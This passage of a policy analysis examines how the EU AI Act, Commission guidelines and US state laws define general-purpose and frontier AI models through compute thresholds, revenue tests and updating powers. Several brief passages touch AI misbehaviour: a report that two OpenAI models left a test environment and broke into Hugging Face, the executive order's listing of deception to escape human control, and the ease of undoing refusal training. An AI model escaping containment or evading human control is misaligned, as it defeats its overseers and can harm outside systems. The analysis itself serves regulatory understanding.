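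The account is plausible, but the dates limit what it can explain. Wang treats the move from uniform duties to tiers as part of the retreat, but the presidency had already proposed tiers on 17 October, about a month before the joint paper became public. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha may have influenced the October note too, since Wang dates their involvement to the middle of the year, though this is an inference. There is fairly good evidence that the two companies helped turn the governments against binding rules, but it does not connect them to any particular phrase in the definitions.

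### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

On 28 November the presidency sent governments a draft that kept the tiers despite the joint paper. The draft has the same title as the October note, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and "very capable" with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model that only equalled the most advanced ones would now count, whereas the October wording had required it to go beyond the state of the art.

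The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP. A model could also enter the upper tier through significant reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, the day the final trilogue began, set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, and removed the test based on business users. The lower threshold covered models such as GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and later Llama 3.1 405B. Without the user test, small models with many business customers were no longer covered unless the Commission designated them individually.

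Neither draft gives a reason for the new number or names who asked for it. The figure of 10^26 had appeared four weeks earlier in President Biden's executive order, so the presidency may have copied it. Negotiators may have lowered it to make up for the lost user test, or as a concession to Parliament. These explanations are guesses. The October note documents the aim of catching the best models of 2024 and 2025, but it does not show how anyone derived either number from that aim.

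The change from 10^26 to 10^25 counts against the theory that European developers got the threshold they wanted. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that Mistral had spent that much training its newest model, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. Mistral would therefore have had good reason to keep 10^26 if it had been choosing the number.

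Developers did gain from another change that week. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it using standard tests, but the December draft required this only in the upper tier. The provider of a model just under the threshold therefore avoided more work than before, which made the lower threshold matter more.

The institutions also disagreed about who could change the threshold later. The November draft used implementing acts, which a committee of national officials votes on and can usually block. The presidency explained that the aim was to involve member states more closely. Parliament preferred delegated acts, which need no such vote but which either Parliament or the Council can veto. The presidency warned governments that it would probably have to concede in some cases, and the December draft used delegated acts for the threshold.

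### The text as adopted

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 3(63) kept the core of the 6 December definition of a general-purpose AI model, including the vague phrases "significant generality" and "wide range of distinct tasks". The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model. In commentaries for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues list the basic duties that follow from it, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training content.

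Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's decision may follow an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

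A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but the model stays in the upper tier if the Commission rejects the provider's argument.

The compute threshold only creates a presumption, so a model can have high-impact capabilities without reaching it. Suppose one model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and performs poorly, while another took 8 × 10^24 and performs as well as the best available. The Act presumes that the first belongs in the upper tier, and its provider has to argue otherwise. The second also belongs there under Article 51's capability test, but someone has to show how capable it is because no presumption applies.

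The capability test and the compute test matched reasonably well in 2023, when only the most advanced models had used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training. But Article 3(64) measures capabilities against the most advanced models, while the compute threshold is fixed, so every year without an amendment, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in more models that plainly lack them.

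The adopted text differs from the draft of 6 December in several ways:

| Provision | Draft of 6 December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research models | No exclusion in the definition | Excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market |
| Recital on models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training | They "can display significant generality" | They "should be considered to display" it |
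| Systemic risk | Requires a large effect on the market through reach, and harmful effects on health, safety, rights or society | Requires a significant effect on the market through reach, or through such harmful effects |
| Updating the threshold | The Commission "is empowered" to amend it | The Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art |

The exclusion for research models was in the November draft, disappeared on 6 December and then came back. The change from "and" to "or" in the definition of systemic risk matters more. Under the draft wording, a provider could have argued that a model with few users lacked the reach to pose a systemic risk, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon. The adopted wording makes that argument much harder.

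The test based on business users also returned in a weaker form. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. One criterion is reach, which is presumed when a model has 10,000 registered business users, but reaching that number no longer puts the model in the upper tier automatically.

The Commission "shall" make amendments when necessary, but it decides for itself when they are. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

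### Disagreement, haste or design

The Act regulates both general-purpose models and general-purpose systems because the Council had written rules for systems and Parliament had written rules for models. The presidency described its November draft as a merger of the two. The merger left part of the problem Mozilla had raised in 2022 unsolved. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a language model to grade students. Grading is a high-risk use, and it is unclear whether the teacher or the school becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. Putting the duty on the model's developer would also be difficult, because the developer can't foresee every such use.

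The definition of systemic risk has a similar gap. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Lenhart and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether discrimination, for example, qualifies, because it also occurs in much older automated systems. The phrase was already in the November draft. The list of harms that accompanied it had changed by 6 December, which suggests that negotiators paid more attention to the list than to the phrase. People who later worked on the code of practice for these models argued about what the phrase meant.

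The drafts show fewer clear signs of haste than one might expect. The best example is in the draft of 6 December, which let the AI Office classify a model whose capabilities or impact were equivalent to "points a) and b)". Point (b) had been the test of market reach, but that test had been removed and (b) was now the AI Office's own power to classify, so the provision, read literally, referred to itself. The adopted Act refers only to point (a). Haste may also explain the missing definition of "AI model", since the term became central only in June 2023 and the later drafts define "floating-point operation" but not "model". No document records that anyone meant to leave the definition out or noticed that it was missing.

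In October 2023, officials meant to leave the vague words "competently" and "wide range", now in Article 3(63), open only until the Commission adopted benchmarks. The November note still described a power to specify the technical elements of general-purpose models, and a draft recital of 6 December called for a power to update the "technical elements of the definition". But the articles of both drafts gave the Commission power over the thresholds and the criteria for the upper tier, and none over the basic definition. The adopted Act also omits the recital's sentence about updating the definition. The Commission can therefore change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, but not the definition of a general-purpose model, and has had to explain Article 3(63) through guidelines that do not bind the courts.

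## How has the European Commission made the Act's open terms precise?

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, several terms that decide its scope were still open. The European Commission has since interpreted the main ones in guidelines, which makes the Act a useful test of leaving definitions until later. Legislators had already set the dates on which duties would start, so if the guidelines came after those dates, companies would have to guess how the Commission would interpret the terms.

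The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has announced that it will do so according to its own interpretation. A company that prefers a different interpretation has to be ready to defend it in court.

### "AI system" and autonomy

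Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are dated 6 February, four days later. The Commission formally adopted a final version on 29 July.

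The Commission reads "varying levels of autonomy" so broadly that the phrase excludes very little. A system needs only "some reasonable degree of independence", which rules out systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for someone to type in every input still meets this condition if it produces the output itself, without a person controlling or exactly specifying the result. The level of autonomy above that minimum does not affect whether the Act applies, but it matters later, when a provider of a high-risk system decides how people should oversee it.

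The definition also mentions adaptiveness, but only as something a system "may" have, so a system that never learns after release can qualify. That leaves inference to separate AI from ordinary software. The Commission accepts two families of technique as inference: machine learning, and logic-based methods that reason from knowledge experts have encoded. It then excludes four kinds of software:

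| Excluded software | One of the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Tools that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods | A model that predicts network traffic to allocate satellite bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | A dashboard showing total sales and average sales per region |
| Classical heuristics (hand-written problem-solving rules) | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules |
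| Simple prediction | A forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |

The Commission excludes even software that uses machine learning if it doesn't go beyond "basic data processing", and one sign that it doesn't is that people have used it for many years. Length of use is an odd test, because an old method can do as much harm as a new one. Banks have long used logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating probabilities, to score loan applicants, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The guidelines name logistic regression in the passage on optimisation. Read narrowly, the passage excludes only tools that speed up such methods, but a bank could read it as excluding the methods themselves.

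The chess example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, and the chess program works by searching. The sales forecast that the 2021 proposal covered is now probably outside the definition, since the guidelines exclude store-demand forecasts that only predict an average. However, a fitted trend line is a little more complicated than an average.

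The Commission concedes that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that officials must assess each system individually. It adds that the vast majority of AI systems have no duties under the Act. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore matters mainly when someone, such as a bank, uses it for a prohibited or high-risk purpose, or when the Act requires transparency.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

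The guidelines on general-purpose models had a harder job, because Article 3(63) defines these models in such vague terms. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a compute threshold as a substitute. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), kept the approach and changed most of the details:

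| | Working paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Output | Text or images | Text or speech, images from text, or video from text |
| Legal form | Rebuttable presumption | "Indicative criterion" with exceptions |
| Model trained only on code | Could escape as too narrow | Code counts as text, and the example is gone |
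| Further training by the same company | Could create a new model | Remains part of the same model |

The Commission based the threshold on the Act's recital about models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training. Officials estimated the compute used to train real models of about that size. Their first set included several research models that universities and non-profit groups had trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later dropped these as unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold.

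The new threshold fits the recital only loosely. By the usual approximation, a model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, compared with 1.7 trillion to reach 10^22. One of the eight models in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount by most standards. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, so it is above the threshold despite being smaller than the recital requires. A court could give the recital more weight than the guidelines because legislators adopted the recital.

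In April, a company planning a text model of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would have expected to have duties under the Act, but by July it would not. The change was inconvenient, but it shows the advantage of putting a number in guidelines. Officials learned from the consultation that their sample was poor and corrected the number within three months, without amending the Act.

The criterion can misclassify models in either direction, so the Commission allows exceptions both ways. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it exceptionally meets both requirements. These exceptions rely on the vague terms that the threshold replaced, and the guidelines never define "competently".

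Officials had planned benchmarks for competence in October 2023, but in April 2025 the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to be reliable criteria. The final guidelines mention only that the Commission may use them in future. The closest thing to guidance on how competent a model must be is an example of a sound-effects model that can produce speech but loses consistency within a short conversation. The Commission treats that model as too narrow, which shows that very poor performance doesn't count as competent, but not how good a model has to be.

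### Three models, step by step

To classify a model under the guidelines, a developer compares the model's compute with 10^23 FLOP, checks its type of output, considers whether an exception applies, and then compares its compute with 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the first threshold and produces text, so the criterion points to a general-purpose model. But the model does one narrow task, so the exception applies and its provider has none of the duties for general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold is then irrelevant. The speech-to-text service had the same result under Parliament's 2023 definition.

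The annex's model with 3.8 billion parameters generates text but, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, doesn't meet the criterion. If it could also translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code, all reasonably well, it could still be a general-purpose model by exception. Its provider would then have the basic duties, including having a copyright policy. The guidelines don't specify who has to show that such a model is competent, so its developer could reasonably assume that these duties don't apply until the AI Office disagrees.

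Llama 3.1 405B generates text and handles many tasks, so it is clearly general-purpose. Its compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP also places it under the presumption of systemic risk. Meta could argue that the model is now far behind the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that the level of the most advanced models rises over time. But the Commission would also consider that the model's compute is nearly four times the threshold. It rejects the argument that safety measures have removed the risk, because it treats those measures as part of the provider's duties. If Meta put the model on the European market at its release in 2024, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

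### What counts as training, and as release

The annex to the guidelines settles most of the questions about how to count Nemotron 3 Ultra's training compute. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer counts the compute used for pre-training, later training and generating private synthetic data, including samples it discarded. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model used to teach a smaller one. The simple formula based on total parameters applies only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, the developer can count the operations actually performed, which supports counting only the active parameters.

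Estimates are allowed to be off by 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. This margin seems fair for a forecast made before training begins, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks.

The Commission also gave "placing on the market" a broad meaning. It covers offering a model through an app or a download. It also covers using a model only inside the company if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, so a developer can't always avoid the Act by keeping a model internal.

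### The one-third test

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

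For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold for systemic risk. If the company updates the whole model, meeting the test would take about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original training data. The Commission chose a relative test to treat large and small models alike, since training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

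If a company modifying a model doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the company uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, this limit is just over a quarter of the one that would apply if the company knew the compute. The original developer can remove this difference by publishing the model's compute.

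A company that passes the test with an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission.

The one-third test is a poor guide to risk when a small change has a large effect. A company can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests using far less than a third of the original compute. Under the Commission's underlying principle, this could still be a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines give exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 criterion but none here. The European Commission's *General FAQ* goes further and presents the one-third figure as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. This gives companies that fine-tune models welcome certainty, but it leaves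 out some changes that the broader principle would have covered.

### Fifteen days' notice

The Commission published the guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began on 2 August. The AI Office had expected to publish them in May or June. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the Commission had "finally published" them.

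Two weeks is very little time for a company to work out whether it is a provider, document how it trained a model and write a copyright policy. Developers of models close to 10^23 FLOP had the most reason to complain, because that number is not in the Act. The largest developers were better placed because the 10^25 threshold had been in the Act for a year, although they too had to wait for the rules on counting compute.

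The consequences were milder than the dates suggest, because the Commission could not impose fines for these duties until 2 August 2026, more than twelve months after the definition appeared. Providers of models already on the market had a further year to comply, and the AI Office invited companies that expected difficulties to contact it. The arrangement was still hardest on the most conscientious providers, because a company that wanted to comply from the first day had only two weeks to prepare.

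### The 2026 omnibus

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in a regulation signed on 8 July 2026, part of a package known as the omnibus. The official text on EUR-Lex leaves the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" unchanged, along with the 10^25 threshold in Article 51. It adds definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, which receive lighter treatment under some provisions.

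The main change in definition is to "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI in regulated products is high-risk. Legislators added a purpose criterion, under which a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be outside the definition, unless a fault in it could make the lift unsafe.

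The new dates probably matter more to companies than the new definitions:

| Provisions | Earlier start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

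Legislators justified the high-risk delay by citing late technical standards, guidance and appointments of national authorities. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, a step due in August 2025. The missing material mostly concerned how to comply, not whom the law covered. Still, the delay shows that duties can be postponed when they depend on details that others have yet to supply. The general-purpose duties avoided such a delay, partly because one body could both interpret the terms and enforce the rules.

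The omnibus also postponed a decision about scope. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which high-risk products can skip some of the Act's requirements because other EU laws already protect people equally well. Until it does, manufacturers won't know whether their products will benefit.

### Unchanged numbers, new powers

The Commission has changed its own numbers more readily than the one in the Act. It raised the proposed 10^22 threshold within three months, but in April 2026 its FAQ still listed the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, along with the guidelines' figures of 10^23 and one third. In July, legislators left 10^25 unchanged and kept the Commission's power to change it, which lasts until August 2029 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

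It is less clear whether the Commission has designated any individual model as carrying systemic risk. It has had the power to do so since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). More than 30 companies received its first requests for information, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Mills dates the requests to 1 September, about a week later than Mätzler does. They covered safety, security and copyright, which concern providers' duties. Such requests do little to test the Act's definitions, since a large developer can't realistically argue that its main model isn't general-purpose.

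Critics have focused on how actively the Commission uses its powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reported. On 11 September a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

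*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission still faced complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The models in these disputes are among the most advanced in the world, so the Act covers them on almost any reading. A dispute over a small model that performs unusually well, or over a modification that takes little compute but makes a large model more dangerous, would be a harder test of the guidelines.

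## How have US laws defined "frontier model"?

Most American attempts to define frontier models use the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, which first appeared in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. California put the threshold into a statute in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change the number, whereas the European Commission can amend its own compute threshold.

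### The executive order

Under the order's capability description, a "dual-use foundation model" had to have broad training data, "at least tens of billions of parameters", uses in many contexts and strong skills at dangerous tasks. Besides weapons design, these tasks included finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and using deception to escape human control. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and it still qualified if its developer added safeguards.

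The description had little immediate effect because the reporting duties relied on the interim compute thresholds. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of 2024 used no more than 5 × 10^25 operations, so the main threshold applied only to models that used more compute than any of them.

*Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions of AI (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), reports that companies found the order's definition manageable because they were already testing their models for security risks. Civil rights and labour groups objected that the order's most concrete category of model concerned only national security, which left discrimination and surveillance to weaker policies.

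### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's Senate Bill 1047 went through two quite different definitions in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The second criterion would have covered smaller models as training became more efficient.

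After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the alternative and added a cost test. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. At first the test would have changed nothing, because training at that scale already cost more than $100 million, but it would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $110 million when the law took effect and prices then halved, a model would need about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to pass the cost test. After a second halving, it would need about 3.6 × 10^26.

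The cost test would also have left the agency that was due to take over the compute figures in 2027 with little power to widen the definition, though the agency could easily have narrowed it. Lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25, for example, would have added no model that cost less than $100 million, and only a new statute could have changed the cost figure.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

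### SB 53 and the revenue test

Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, does not cover smaller models either. Legislators kept the 10^26 threshold and replaced most of the earlier bill's safety requirements with transparency duties. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

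Under the statute's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A foundation model is one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

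These three conditions closely follow the European Parliament's wording of June 2023, which EU negotiators later dropped. California's definition therefore has the same problem with models that turn out more general than their developers planned. SB 53 also lacks the executive order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and because of the word "broad", a model trained only on biological data may not count as a foundation model at all, however much compute it used. Yet the statute lists help with making biological weapons among its catastrophic risks.

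A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it is a frontier developer and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on risks from using their models internally.

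The revenue test also affects enforcement. The section on civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under that section.

Legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an earlier analysis by the committee. They later raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check than compute, and a company knows by January which group it is in. But revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the basic duties.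 The rule on affiliates does stop a large company from avoiding the test by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

### New York replaces its definition

New York's legislature passed its own definition in June 2025 in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with legislative leaders to replace its cost thresholds with a revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, before the act's effective date of 1 January 2027, so no company ever had to comply with the original definition.

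The table compares the two versions with the laws that share California's approach. The rows on Illinois and the federal draft rely on *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado), which reports that both match California's language.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue or spending test | Derived models | Who may update the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | Counts original training and later modifications; no rule on distillation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
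| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Above 10^26, at a compute cost above $100 million | No revenue test; duties require over $100 million in total compute spending | Includes distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million | Legislature; no review process |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Legislature; a state office may recommend changes yearly from 2028 |
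| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Legislature, by amending the act |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Congress, by amending the act |

New York now uses a definition that companies already had to apply in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this may ease compliance across states. The new definition is in some ways broader than New York's original one. It has no cost test, so models above 10^26 operations remain covered as computing gets cheaper, and it explicitly counts training after the original run. Smaller frontier developers now have some duties, whereas the original act put duties only on "large developers".

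The main provision the amendment removed was the rule on distillation, in which developers use a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The original act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act covers such a model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

But the lost rule would mainly have applied to large developers that sold small, cheap versions of their own best models. A company was a large developer only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so an outsider whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled copy would have had no duties.

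New York also dropped a test based on how much companies spend on training. Under the amended act, a developer that has spent $300 million on a frontier model but earns $50 million a year has only the basic duties, whereas the original act would have imposed all of them.

The two states still impose different duties on developers. New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York lawmakers adopted much of California's text but kept several of their own provisions.

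### The costs of copying

A copied definition can be used for a purpose its drafters did not have in mind. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. They chose its $500 million threshold for a law about publishing documents and reporting incidents, but Illinois now uses the same kind of test to determine who must pay for audits. The threshold may suit audits too, but California's debate gives little reason to think so.

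Copying also makes the definition harder to change. New York's legislators reproduced California's words instead of referring to California's statute, so if California amended its definition, New York's would stay the same. New York gave up its own wording to match California's, and the first state to revise its definition would end that uniformity. The instructions for California's yearly review mention federal and international thresholds but not those of other states.

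*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) argues that only the federal government can guarantee a single, current standard, and that state laws lack the EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold, which no model on the market had passed when the executive order appeared, and cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. If Congress enacted the House draft's definition, it would solve the problem of differing state laws but keep the threshold that Maldonado criticises.

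### Terms that officials may have to settle

Many companies build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and people disagree about whether these companies must count the compute used to train the original model. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and had to count Alibaba's training compute, it might become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this had happened, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used.

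Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and Airbnb added 10^23. The total exceeds the threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used only a thousandth of the required amount. This wording seems to exclude Airbnb, but it refers to the definition of a frontier model, which counts compute cumulatively, so it could also be read to include Airbnb. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) takes the narrower view of New York's identical text, at least for companies that only use others' models or build applications on them.

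Curl points out that the narrower reading also creates a problem, because companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which sell AI tools to programmers and lawyers, could fine-tune open-weight models to near-frontier performance without becoming subject to the law. Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. SB 1047 would have dealt with the problem through a separate threshold for fine-tuning, initially 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million, which would have excluded Airbnb's small modification in the example but included a very large one.

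Distillation raises a similar question. Curl suggests that officials may need to add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, though the SB 53 definition does not mention this. The European Commission's guidelines leave that compute out. SB 53 also lacks the guidelines' explicit rules on synthetic data and failed experiments. Cavello and colleagues say it is unclear whether SB 53 counts the growing amount of compute that models use to reason after release. The law's use of "training run" and "modifications" suggests that it does not.

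SB 53 also lets large developers define some terms themselves. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The framework must also set out the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators thus required companies to assess capability by measures they choose, rather than including capability in the scope definition, which would have required officials to measure it. This approach suits a technology that companies understand better than the state does, but it also lets a company choose a test that its models are unlikely to fail.

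Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so the office's enforcement decisions may be the first practical guide to what these terms mean. Courts would decide any case that a developer contested. Curl warns that settling definitions through litigation could take years, and urges officials to issue guidance first.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must recommend whether and how to update them so that, for example, "frontier model" covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This relative standard guides the department's recommendations and is not a test for developers.

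The department reports to the legislature and can only recommend changes to the statute's definitions, although Curl's article describes it as able to update the definition of a frontier model. Ordinary California statutes take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest, and only if the legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it.

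Earlier proposals gave officials more power. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex. Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns and replaced it with yearly advice from the department.

The governor's expert group recommended in June 2025 that policymakers be able to replace the metrics as well as change the numbers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) acknowledged that state agencies might lack the capacity or knowledge to update definitions well. It recommended predictable reviews, set procedures and a competent body with enough resources. SB 53 provides for predictable reviews but separates them from the power to act on the results.

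The department's instructions also favour the kind of definition California already has, which is based on compute. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. A compute-based definition meets the first two aims fairly well and the third only roughly, while a capability test cannot be applied before training. The Assembly committee expected the department to be free to recommend criteria based on capabilities, but the department would have to justify doing worse on at least one of these aims.

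The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Its first report will show how it weighs these aims. The Reason Foundation, which prefers SB 53 to the vetoed bill, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating the definition.

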